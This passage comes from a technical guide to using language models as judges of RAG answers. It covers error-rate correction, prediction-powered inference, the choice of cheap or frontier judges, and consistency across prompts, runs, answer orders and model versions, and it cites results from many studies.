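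Most of the gap probably comes from ties. The raw figures leave out every pair that the humans called a tie, while the kappas appear to include them. A kappa of 0.511 would mean that the best judge matched about 67% of all the human verdicts. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was only about 10 points. No standard discount therefore applies to published agreement figures, and a reader has to find out which cases each figure leaves out.

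Norman and colleagues also recommend running a judge several times and showing it each pair in both orders, because a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts on every run, but it strongly favoured one position, picking the answer there about 69% of the time. The experimenters turned off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may understate what some of these judges can do. None of the three benchmarks tests faithfulness to retrieved passages.

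### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Once a team knows a judge's two error rates, it can use the correction given earlier to estimate the true share of good answers. In the 100-answer example, the judge passed 97.5% of the good answers, 60% of the bad ones and 90% overall, so the estimated share of good answers is (0.90 − 0.60) / (0.975 − 0.60) = 80%.

The correction matters most when the system being judged changes. Suppose a new retriever lowers the judge's pass rate from 90% to 87%. The true share of good answers then falls from 80% to (0.87 − 0.60) / 0.375 = 72%. The 8-point drop in quality looks like a 3-point drop because the judge accepts most of the additional bad answers.

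The correction also magnifies any error in the estimated error rates. The 95% interval for this judge's false acceptance rate ran from 39% to 78%, so a pass rate of 90% could mean that anywhere from 62% to 87% of answers are good. If a better model makes fewer but subtler mistakes, the corrected figure will be too high, and it will be impossible to tell from the judge's scores.

In ARES, Saad-Falcon and colleagues use a related method called prediction-powered inference to combine a few human labels with many judge verdicts. In its simplest form, the method takes the judge's pass rate on many unlabelled answers and adds the human pass rate minus the judge's pass rate on the labelled answers. In the example, people passed 80 of the 100 labelled answers and the judge passed 90, so the difference is −0.10. If the judge passes 90% of another 10,000 answers, the estimated pass rate is 0.90 − 0.10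 = 0.80.

This version needs labelled answers from the same population as the unlabelled ones. For the new retriever, carrying over the old 10-point difference would give 77% instead of 72%, so the team would have to label some new answers first.

The extra verdicts help more when the judge is accurate, and a poor judge adds little information however many verdicts it gives. With 100 human labels and no judge, the estimate of 80% has a margin of error of 7.8 points. Adding this judge's verdicts on 10,000 more answers reduces the margin only to 7.1 points, about the same as labelling another 22 answers by hand. If the judge had made just two mistakes in each direction, the margin would be about 4 points, which would otherwise take nearly 400 human labels.

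In their main experiment, Saad-Falcon and colleagues ranked nine artificial RAG systems, made by mixing good and bad examples in known proportions. They used 300 human labels, 78% fewer than the 1,350 needed for a baseline with 150 labelled answers from each system, and their rankings were slightly better.

The ARES paper also reports a test on answers that people had labelled for faithfulness. On one set of dialogue replies, the trained judge classified only 62.5% of answers correctly, but the corrected estimate was that 47.8% were faithful, close to the true 45.8%. A corrected average can therefore be accurate even when the judge is too unreliable to use for deciding whether a particular answer should reach a user.

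*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, a paper from the ICLR 2025 machine-learning conference, proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller still. The larger saving with ARES doesn't contradict this, because it came from using one set of labels for nine systems. The limit matters most to a team whose system already runs on the strongest model available, because the team may not be able to find a more accurate judge. But checking a claim against a short passage may be easier than writing a good answer, in which case even the same model could be accurate enough as a judge to save more labels.

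### Whether the judge has to be a frontier model

Leung and colleagues tested this on eight judges, whose prices differed by a factor of up to 49. The judges checked 624 citations from one long report on 25 topics, including Amtrak and penguins. For each citation, they decided whether the source was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim, for a total of 1,248 decisions. People judged 79.3% of the sources relevant but only 18.4% of the claims supported, because about 60% of the claims had deliberate errors or bad citations.

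| Judge | Relative cost | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.523 | 0.590 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.636 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5 | 0.542 | 0.580 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.463 | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.322 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.551 | 0.701 |

GPT-5-mini was the best judge of relevance and cost about a twenty-third as much as Opus. Opus scored highest on support, but Leung and colleagues found no clear winner on that measure because the judges' confidence intervals all overlapped. When judges have all graded the same items, overlapping intervals are weak evidence that they are equally good. Counting the citations that only one of two judges got right would have been a more sensitive test.

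The labelling process could have favoured both leaders, GPT-5-mini on relevance and Opus on support, because both were among the six models that first labelled the citations. A human then reviewed the models' decisions and settled the 378 on which they disagreed. On those 378, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini overtook Opus on support, so the case for GPT-5-mini on relevance is stronger than the case for Opus on support. However, the test in the relevance rubric was whether the source provided "supporting information", which overlaps with the question about support. Some of Sonnet's apparent errors on relevance may come from reading that phrase strictly.

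Judges with similar kappas made very different mistakes. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini had kappas of 0.590 and 0.580 on support, but GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% of the supported claims and GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18%. The published scores imply that GPT-OSS-120B accepted only about 2% of the unsupported claims, compared with about 14% for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-OSS-120B, the cheapest judge in the study, would therefore be a good choice for keeping bad citations away from users if the team could accept losing or rechecking nearly half of the good ones. It would be a poor way to estimate how many citations are good.

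These results all come from one document full of planted errors. They are good evidence that a more expensive judge isn't necessarily better, but the judges' ranking could easily change on another collection.

### Where small judges keep up and where they fail

ContextualJudgeBench, the set of 2,000 answer pairs from Xu and colleagues, includes tests with passages like those a RAG judge has to read. Its results show separately the skills that a single score would combine. The original study tested o1, which scored highest overall, and MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained only to decide whether a text supports a claim.

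Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, in *RAGferee*, later tested reward models, which give an answer a numerical score without writing a rationale. They trained their own on just 4,000 pairs of RAG answers, choosing pairs in which the better answer was more faithful or more relevant, or was a proper refusal. The table compares the largest of these, with 24 billion parameters, with the best general-purpose reward model in their tests, Skywork-27B:

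| Test | o1 | MiniCheck-7B | Skywork-27B | RAGferee-24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer an answer to a needless refusal | 96.0% | 93.6% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Prefer a refusal to an invented answer | 48.4% | 20.4% | 23.2% | 81.6% |
| Faithfulness, question answering | 84.4% | 83.2% | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2% | 70.4% | 61.2% | 75.6% |
| Conciseness, question answering | 15.3% | not tested | 43.5% | 76.5% |
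| All eight tests | 55.3% | not tested | 59.7% | 75.2% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because o1 had to choose the right answer in both orders, while the other three scored each answer separately and had to be right only once. If o1 was right in both orders on 55.3% of pairs, its average accuracy in a single order could be as high as 55.3 + 44.7/2 = 77.7%, so RAGferee's overall score of 75.2% doesn't prove that it is a better judge than o1. But the same calculation gives o1 at most 74.2% on proper refusals, below RAGferee's 81.6%, and at most 57.7% on conciseness, below RAGferee's 76.5%. The fairest overall comparison is with Skywork-27B, which RAGferee beat by 15.5 points.

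MiniCheck comes close to o1 on faithfulness in question answering, but it selects the proper refusal only 20.4% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because it checks for text that supports a statement. No text supports a sentence such as "the passages do not give the date", whereas an invented answer may repeat many words from the passages. To confirm that the refusal is right, the judge has to check all the passages and establish that the information is missing.

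Training can also make a judge worse at recognizing when a refusal is the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B, prompted as an ordinary model, preferred the proper refusal in 43.2% of pairs. Skywork-8B, a judge trained from a model of the same family on general preferences, did so in only 12.0%. Coman and colleagues blame a lack of refusals in such judges' training data, which they say makes the judges tend to prefer any direct answer. They also trained their own models without showing them the passages, and overall accuracy fell from 70–75% to 52–57%, barely above guessing. The small judges needed practice at comparing answers with passages as well as examples of good and bad answers.

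MiniCheck's reliability also varies with the kind of text. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, needed a judge for a research assistant that runs on a group's own computers, and they didn't want to send unpublished work to a provider. They tested a version of MiniCheck with under one billion parameters on 120 human-labelled responses, measuring how often it scored a good response higher than a bad one, so 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.950 on question answering, the task they needed it for, but only 0.708 on summaries and 0.723 on descriptions written from structured data. They rightly treat the check as valid only for question answering. Even there, the sample is small, and the team still has to choose a threshold and measure the two error rates at that threshold.

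Small judges do best when they are given the correct answer. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on maths, science and general reasoning questions. Each judge saw the correct answer and decided whether another model's solution was right. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, got 89.55% of these verdicts right with replies of at most ten tokens.

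When the task changed to rating chatbot conversations from 1 to 5, with no correct answer to compare against, Phi-4 dropped to ninth place and a version of it trained to reason came first. The results support using a small judge where reference answers exist, but Laddha and colleagues didn't test a frontier judge on the same verdicts, so they can't show whether one would have done better. Their test also had no retrieved passages.

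Human annotations can serve a similar purpose to a reference answer. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) describe FaithJudge, which includes in the judge's prompt other answers based on the same source, with the unsupported parts marked by people. They tested it on FaithBench, a set of article summaries chosen because automatic detectors often disagreed about them. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good summaries passed and the share of bad ones failed.

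Without notes, the best judge reached 68.8%. With human notes on nine other summaries of the same article, o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, reached 84.0%. It wrongly passed 74 of 396 bad summaries (19%) and failed 27 of 203 good ones (13%). Qwen-2.5 7B, a small open model, reached 71.9% with the notes, higher than every larger judge without them, so on this test human notes helped more than a stronger model did. On retrieval-based question answering, the gain for FaithJudge was smaller, from 81.6% to 85.4%.

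Tamber and colleagues needed annotated answers for every source, so their method suits a fixed set of test questions that a team runs again after each change to its system. It doesn't help with a new question from a user, because nobody has annotated answers for it.

At the other extreme are tasks on which every judge does badly. In *Time to REFLECT*, the judge scores a research agent's original work and a copy with one small inserted error, and it succeeds only if the original gets the higher score. The best result on any of the three parts of the test was 54.5%, for errors in the use of tools. On the finished reports, these were some of the results:

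| Judge | Originals scored higher than the altered copy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% |

Ties count as failures, so a judge can score below 50% without being worse than a coin toss. A judge that gives whole-number scores may well give both versions of a long report a 4, even if it finds signs that one sentence is wrong. The low figures are therefore partly due to the format, which leaves little room to register a single error. Judging smaller pieces of the work was more effective than scoring it as a whole, which is also the idea behind claim-by-claim checking. For a long RAG answer, changing the format may therefore help more than buying a stronger judge, and the open GPT-OSS-120B came within a point of the best proprietary model.

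The strongest judges in these comparisons are all older than the current flagships. Newer models may be better at judging refusals or long reports, or cheap models may now judge as well as the strongest ones. A team can find out by adding one flagship and two or three cheap models to its own test.

### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge

If a cheap judge does well on most answers, a team can keep it for those and send the rest to a stronger judge or a person. The simplest rule is to route by category. If the cheap judge fails on refusals, the team can send all refusals elsewhere, even when the judge's confidence is high. Refusals can be detected without a model. Fischer and colleagues match answers against a list of typical phrases and settle the ambiguous ones by hand.

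Within a category, the team needs a way to identify uncertain verdicts. It can send on cases in which the judge's two most likely verdicts have similar probabilities, as described earlier, but Norman and colleagues found that most of the providers they used do not reveal these probabilities. The team can also run two cheap judges and send on the cases in which they disagree. In the citation study by Leung and colleagues, most pairs of judges agreed on 82% to 88% of decisions, so this rule would send on roughly one decision in seven. It misses any error that both judges make, so two judges that tend to make different errors work better than two that nearly always agree.

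The direction of a judge's errors also affects which verdicts to recheck. The judge in the 100-answer example passed 12 bad answers and failed only 2 good ones, so rechecking its doubtful passes would be more useful than rechecking the answers it failed. GPT-OSS-120B made the opposite mistake in the citation study, so rechecking the claims it rejected would be more useful there.

The labelled set can show whether the scheme works before anyone pays for it. Suppose the judge in the example, which made 14 mistakes, marks 20 of its 100 answers as doubtful, and a stronger judge gets 17 of those 20 right. If the 20 include 9 of the first judge's mistakes, 5 of its mistakes remain and the stronger judge adds 3, so the total falls from 14 to 8. If the 20 include only 3 of the mistakes, which is about what a random choice would catch, the total is 11 + 3 = 14, the same as before.

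The stronger judge's accuracy should also be measured on the doubtful cases, because it will probably be lower there than on the whole set. Leung and colleagues used six labelling models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that on the citations that divided them, each model matched the human decision on support only 43% to 67% of the time. For cases like these, a person is a better second judge than a more expensive model. People should also grade a small random sample of the cheap judge's high-confidence verdicts, since the scheme never sends those to a second judge.

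## Testing how far the verdict depends on the prompt, the rubric and the run

A judge's error rates belong to one combination of model, prompt, rubric and settings. If any of these changes, the verdicts can change even though the answers have not. A team can test each source of change separately by storing some human-labelled answers with their passages and grading them again:

| Source of change | What to vary | What to compare |
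|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nothing (run the same prompt several times, on at least two days) | How often the verdict stays the same |
| Wording and answer order | The phrasing of the instructions, or the order of two answers | Agreement between the versions, minus agreement between repeats |
| Rubric | The verdict categories and the rules for using them | Agreement with people in each category |
| Judge model | The model or its version | Individual verdicts and both error rates |

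The repeat test has to come first, because chance also affects the results of the other three tests. If a judge gives the same verdict on only 90% of answers when the same prompt is run twice, 88% agreement between two wordings is little evidence that the wording matters.

### Repeating the same prompt

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0, the model should always pick the most likely token, but its replies can still vary between runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the judge's own majority verdict. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on about a third of the pairs, but on 28% of pairs, more than a fifth of runs went against the majority. At temperature 0, the average fell to 2.8% for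 GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Most RAG teams would probably see less variation than this, because Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and shuffled the answer order between runs. The shuffling means that some of the disagreement may come from the order rather than from chance.

Taking a majority vote over several runs makes the verdict more reliable, but the gains are slow. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, three runs about 90% and eleven runs 95%. On the less stable half of the pairs, it took 15 runs to reach 90%. It is usually better to run the judge three times and send any split verdict to a person or a stronger judge. If a judge would pass an answer in 70% of runs, three runs will disagree 1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³ = 63% of the time, so this catches many of the unstable cases at three times the cost of a single run rather than fifteen times.

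Repeated runs on a single day can make a judge look steadier than it is. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small pilot study of RAG answers, found that outputs at temperature 0 agreed within a day but shifted between days. One case received the same verdicts in 9 of 10 runs on one day and the opposite verdicts in all three runs six days later. Either the answering model or the judge could have caused the shift. Grading stored answers again on another day would show whether it was the judge.

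### Rewording the instructions

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured the effect of wording on 25 judges with 880 test items. Each judge saw an item under two instructions that asked for the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" It also saw the same instruction twice. The cost of rewording is the agreement between repeats minus the agreement between wordings:

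| Task | Possible verdicts | Average cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Pick the better of two replies | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Pick the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Much of the difference comes from the five-point scale, which gives the judge more ratings to switch between. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings of 1 to 3 into "low" and 4 to 5 into "high", the loss on the first task fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. For a RAG judge, this favours a pass or fail on each claim over a score for the whole answer.

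The subtraction can mislead when a judge is very noisy. Rewording the prompt reduced one DeepSeek V4 Flash setup's agreement by only 0.2 points on the five-point task, but its scores already differed on 37% of the summaries when the same prompt was repeated, so rewording had little room to reduce agreement further. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results from judges whose repeat agreement is below 90%.

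The software used to run the judge also affects its consistency. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its rating on a five-point scale 99.8% of the time when called directly, but only 68.4% of the time inside an agent program that sent 50 items at once. A team should therefore run these tests in the setup it will use.

Agreement between wordings doesn't show which wording is better. For that, the verdicts need human labels, which Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, took from two TREC collections. They asked 15 researchers and 15 language models to write prompts for judging whether a passage is relevant to a query, and ended up with 72 usable prompts. These are the average results with GPT-4o as the judge:

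| Task | Prompts written by models | Prompts written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant or not (kappa) | 0.434 | 0.270 |
| Grade from 0 to 3 (kappa) | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Better of two passages (agreement) | 84.9% | 57.8% |

The people who wrote prompts had all published at information-retrieval conferences, yet their prompts did worse than the models' prompts on two of the three tasks and varied far more. On the yes-or-no task, the standard deviation of kappa was about 0.31 for their prompts and 0.05 for the models'. Their prompts had an average kappa of only 0.270 on that task, so at least one must have been close to useless. Arabzadeh and Clarke conclude that grading from 0 to 3 is the format most sensitive to the prompt, but the variances they report for human-written prompts are larger for the other two formats. Graded verdicts from the two smaller judges varied little partly because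 they were almost all poor, with average kappas between 0.004 and 0.102.

One established prompt, UMBRELA, did well on the graded task with all three judges. Arabzadeh and Clarke suggest this is because it breaks relevance down into narrower questions, which leaves the model less room to interpret relevance in its own way.

Other results on wording are mixed. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) reports that the prompt substantially affected judgments of whether an answer was correct, while temperature made little difference. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge kept 92% of its verdicts under a new prompt that asked for reasons first, whereas different judge models agreed with each other 77% to 90% of the time. Without a repeat test, we can't tell how much of the 8% that changed was due to chance.

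None of these studies reworded a question about whether an answer is faithful to its passages. A team can test the effect of rewording with little effort by writing three or four versions of its prompt and comparing their error rates on the labelled answers it has set aside for developing the prompt.

### How much a detailed rubric buys

DataRobot, which sells AI software, ran the study *Judging judges* with its own open-source tool. Its staff labelled 807 RAG answers by hand and used them to test combinations of judge model and prompt. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer. The best setups agreed with the human labels about 96% of the time. A detailed prompt with explicit criteria was the most accurate but used nearly four times as many tokens. A one-sentence yes-or-no prompt with the open model Qwen2.5-72B was a few points less accurate and nearly 20 times cheaper than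 the detailed prompts.

People had passed 62.4% of the answers, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them 62.4% of the time. DataRobot reports only raw agreement, not the two error rates, and doesn't mention setting any answers aside for a final test. Picking the best of many setups on the same answers makes the winner look somewhat better than it is.

The fourfold cost probably wouldn't apply to a judge that reads passages. In the earlier single-call example, the rubric and question took up 500 of the 4,800 input tokens. Making them four times as long would add 1,500 tokens and increase the input by 31%. The extra tokens would cost 1.2 cents per answer at flagship prices, and much less with caching.

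DataRobot began the study because its judge had been giving full credit to answers that wrongly said the information was missing because the system had failed to find it. This inflated results by 10% to 20%. An explicit rule for refusals helps prevent such mistakes.

### Swapping the order of two answers

If a judge compares answers in pairs, the test for order is to show every pair both ways round. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, did this for 650 questions with six answers each. The easy version of their test, SAGE, uses answers from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, one model wrote all six, so they are much closer in quality. The table shows how often a judge's verdict changed when the order did:

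| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

A team comparing two versions of its own system usually faces the hard case, because the answers will often be nearly the same. The judges ran at their default temperatures, so these figures combine the effects of order and chance.

Feng and colleagues suspected that the judges were changing their criteria from pair to pair, so they had a judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair. Inconsistency fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a coherent ranking fell by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so an inconsistency rate of 40% would fall to about 34%. Shifting criteria seem to explain only part of the problem. A self-written rubric can also be consistently wrong about what matters,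 so a person should read it before the judge uses it.

Feng and colleagues also had 20 graduate students judge pairs from 50 of the questions. The students' verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. Different students saw each pair in each order, so these rates measure disagreement between people rather than how often one person changes their mind. They still show that one person's choice is too uncertain to use as the label for a hard pair.

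The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair of answers in both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts conflict. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared this with eight other setups on five judges and found that its value depends on the test set. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, where human raters could also call a tie, it raised the judges' agreement with them by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points. A tie is never correct on LLMBar, so every conflict counted as an error even if one of the two verdicts was right. A team can instead record the conflict and send the pair to a person.

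The strongest remedy on MT-Bench combined judging the answers in both orders with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and a score on each of several criteria. It raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 63.5% to 71.0%, but made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. Soumik's paper says in one place that two improvements remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons and in another that three do, but both counts include these two. On LLMBar, asking for step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude from 74.0% to 87.0%.

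When Soumik showed the judges two identical answers, none preferred either position more than slightly. This test is easy, since a judge only has to notice that the texts match. Formatting had a much larger effect. Given the same content with and without formatting such as headings and bullet points, four of the five judges chose the formatted version in 73% to 97% of 30 sampled pairs, compared with 57% for two human annotators. It therefore makes sense to strip the formatting from both sets of answers before comparing two systems. The judges differed on length. Three preferred answers padded with filler, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones.

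### When scores and choices conflict

A judge's scores can also conflict with its pairwise choices. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, had Llama 3.1 70B score answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The scores and the choice didn't match on 23.32% of the pairs, including pairs in which the judge gave both answers the same score but picked a winner. They also found sets of verdicts that cannot form a ranking, such as A beating B and B beating C, but A not beating C.

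Wang and colleagues attribute much of the first problem to whole-number scores, because a judge can give the same score with very different degrees of confidence. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both receive a 4, but their probability-weighted averages are 4.1 and 3.6. TrustJudge uses these averages on a finer scale. For pairs, it adds each verdict's probabilities across both orders and picks the verdict with the highest total, so a conflict between the orders need not become a tie. With TrustJudge, mismatches between scores and choices fell to 14.89%, and violations of a consistent ranking fell from 15.22% to 4.40%.

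This method needs the probabilities behind the verdict, which many providers don't reveal. Averaging the scores from several runs is a rougher alternative. With TrustJudge, about one pair in seven still had conflicting results, so a team should choose one format and keep to it. It shouldn't treat a rise in average score and a rise in win rate as interchangeable evidence of improvement.

### Mohammadi's pilot: new categories and a new judge

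Mohammadi's pilot, published in November 2026, shows what can happen when the rubric changes. It tests questions that the reference material covers only in part. In one, somebody asks whether they must pay the UK's immigration health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. Mohammadi wrote five such three-part questions and paired each with six versions of the material, covering one, two or all three parts. This gave 30 cases, with 50 covered and 40 uncovered parts in total.

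Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times, and Haiku also judged each part separately. Haiku could mark a covered part as correct, correct with an unsupported claim added, or needlessly unanswered. It could mark an uncovered part as properly left unanswered or as containing an unsupported claim. Refusals on safety or policy grounds had their own category.

The category for added claims was not in the original rubric. Mohammadi introduced it after the first of three hand checks, each covering 30 parts from ten answers, with the judge's verdicts hidden:

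| Check | Rubric | Judge | Parts agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No category for added claims | Haiku 4.5 | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| 2 | Category added | Haiku 4.5 | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Rules for borderline cases added | Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
| 3 | The same | Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

Both disagreements in the first check involved answers with an added claim, for which the rubric had no verdict. Adding a category for these answers exposed more disagreements. Mohammadi reread the 12 in the second check and attributed five to the human labels and three to the judge, and considered four borderline. The new rules stated, for example, that advice counts as a claim only if it states a fact, and that changing "may" to "will" counts as a claim.

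The hardest cases were answers that slightly overstated the source material. In one, the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, and the answer was an unqualified "No". For both the judge and the author, it was hard to tell whether an answer went beyond its source but easy to tell whether it addressed a part of the question. The high kappa in the first check was therefore due to the easier question rather than a better judge.

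Each check used different answers, and the third used only answers from models that had been told to stay within the material, so the rubric isn't the only possible cause of the changes in kappa. With only 30 parts, the difference between 20 and 22 agreements is too small to be meaningful. A cleaner test would grade the same answers under both rubrics, then merge the new category back into the old one. If agreement returned to its former level, the judge would still be as good at the old question, and the new distinction would have caused the drop.

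Mohammadi also ran RAGAS on 20 of the labelled answers, treating any score below 1 as a sign of an unsupported claim. Every answer scored below 1, including the five that Mohammadi had judged clean. RAGAS agreed with Mohammadi on 15 of the 20 answers, as would a rule that failed every answer, while the pilot's own judge agreed on 19. No other threshold separated the clean answers from the rest. RAGAS had counted advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures and sentences such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported claims, so it is a poor choice for systems that are supposed to say when information is missing.

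Finally, Mohammadi had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade all the answers again. Without an instruction to stay within the material, these were the shares of parts that the models handled correctly:

| Judge | Haiku's answers | Llama's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 |

Haiku's lead disappeared when Sonnet judged the same answers. Sonnet found more added claims in both models' answers, particularly Haiku's. Haiku may be a more lenient judge in general, which could explain most of the difference, and self-preference may also have contributed. The 95% interval for the original lead, 0.01 to 0.19, barely excluded zero.

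A larger effect appeared with both judges. With one added sentence telling Haiku to answer only from the material, its rate of unsupported claims on parts the material did not cover fell from 71% to 0% according to the Haiku judge, and from 85% to 2% according to Sonnet. A second judge is most useful when the difference between two systems is small.

The pilot has only 30 cases, two answering models and one human labeller, who also wrote the questions and the rubric. Both judges come from Anthropic. These limits make the exact figures unreliable, but one example is enough to show that a difference between two systems can disappear when the judge changes.

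### Replacing the judge with a newer version

A team's judge can change without the team choosing to change it, because providers update and retire models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared three pairs of successive open models as judges of research proposals and found a different result for each pair. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 seemed stricter than Gemma 3 on a small, specially built test set, but on a larger pool the difference was too small to be sure of.

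Mistral Small 3.2 failed most seriously, giving 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific rationale for each one, so reading a few replies would not have revealed the problem. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in its scores. The same model could still distinguish good code from bad when reviewing it, so a version that works on one task can fail on another.

Zhang and Yang propose grading a fixed set of human-labelled items with both versions, about 200 calls in all, and checking three things in order:

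1. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same verdict, don't use it with that prompt.
2. If it ranks the items differently by more than repeat runs would, grade the old answers again, because no adjustment to the old scores can recover the new order.
3. If only the average has moved, adjust for the difference.

For a pass-or-fail judge, the last step is to measure both error rates again and use them to correct the pass rate. Zhang and Yang chose their thresholds after seeing much of their data, though the thresholds gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of models.

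*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found similar variation in essay scoring. Four of five version changes clearly altered the agreement between the judge's scores and the reference scores. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6. The provider also restricted access to Sonnet 4 during the study. The experimenters noticed within hours because they were regularly running a few fixed items at temperature 0.

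Such fixed items also help show whether a drop in a live score comes from the system or the judge. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), the current judge repeatedly grades the same set of human-labelled answers. Because the answers never change, a shift in their scores can only come from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 trial runs.

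A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will eventually raise a false alarm if a team repeats it often enough. A common rolling test did so on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li's method works like a series of bets, with two accounts that each start with a balance of 1. One is used to bet that the judge has become stricter, and the other to bet that it has become more lenient. The method raises an alarm when either account reaches 40. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and each account has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. The total risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the team checks.

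### Why a stable verdict can still be wrong

All of these tests except the comparisons with human labels measure consistency, and a judge can make the same mistake every time. Norman and colleagues found that reliability does not guarantee validity. On the five-point task in JudgeSense, Claude Haiku's ratings were almost perfectly consistent, but only 6 of the 25 judges matched the human rating on more than 40% of the summaries. The best judge matched 45.2%, while answering "4" every time would have matched 34.8%.

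Majority voting can make an error more stable. If a judge passes a certain bad answer in 70% of runs, a vote over eleven independent runs will pass it 92% of the time, because voting removes random variation around the judge's usual verdict, which here is wrong. Voting doesn't correct a flawed rubric either. At the Romanian agency, where the rubric treated suggestions as faults, more runs would only have repeated the false alarms. Correcting such errors requires checking the verdicts against the passages and changing the rubric or the judge.

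### What to record

Scores stay comparable only if the team can tell what produced them and run the old test again. For every verdict, it should keep:

- the question, the passages and the answer, exactly as the judge saw them
- the full prompt and rubric, with a version number
- the judge's dated model name, the provider, and settings such as temperature, reasoning effort and token limit
- the order of the answers in a pair, and the rules for ties, conflicts and unreadable replies
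- the judge's complete reply and the date.

The team should not use the fixed human-labelled answers when working on the prompt. It should also record the results on those answers separately for each category, because the average can stay the same while false acceptances rise and false rejections fall.

When the team changes the prompt, the rubric or the model, it should run the old and new setups on the fixed answers on the same day and mark the change on any chart of scores. If the two setups disagree more than repeat runs of the same setup do, the team should start a new line on the chart, unless it regrades the earlier answers. This comparison requires the old judge, and hosted models can disappear at short notice, so a team that needs to compare scores over several years has a good reason to use an open model and keep its own copy.

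## Testing whether a judge favours its own model's answers

A team that answers questions with a strong model will often want to use the same model as the judge. The risk is self-preference, where a judge scores its own model's answers higher than their quality warrants. This is hard to measure because those answers may in fact be better. A judge can also be lenient with every model. In Mohammadi's pilot, Haiku's lead over Llama disappeared under a different judge, and either leniency or self-preference could have been the cause.

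Researchers have tried several comparisons, and each can mistake something else for self-preference:

| Comparison | What can look like self-preference |
|---|---|
| How often the judge prefers its own model's answers | Better answers |
| How often it prefers them to equally good answers | Mistakes in deciding which answers are equally good |
| How it grades its own model's answers, compared with other judges' grades for the same answers | Leniency towards every model |

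### Why win rates mislead

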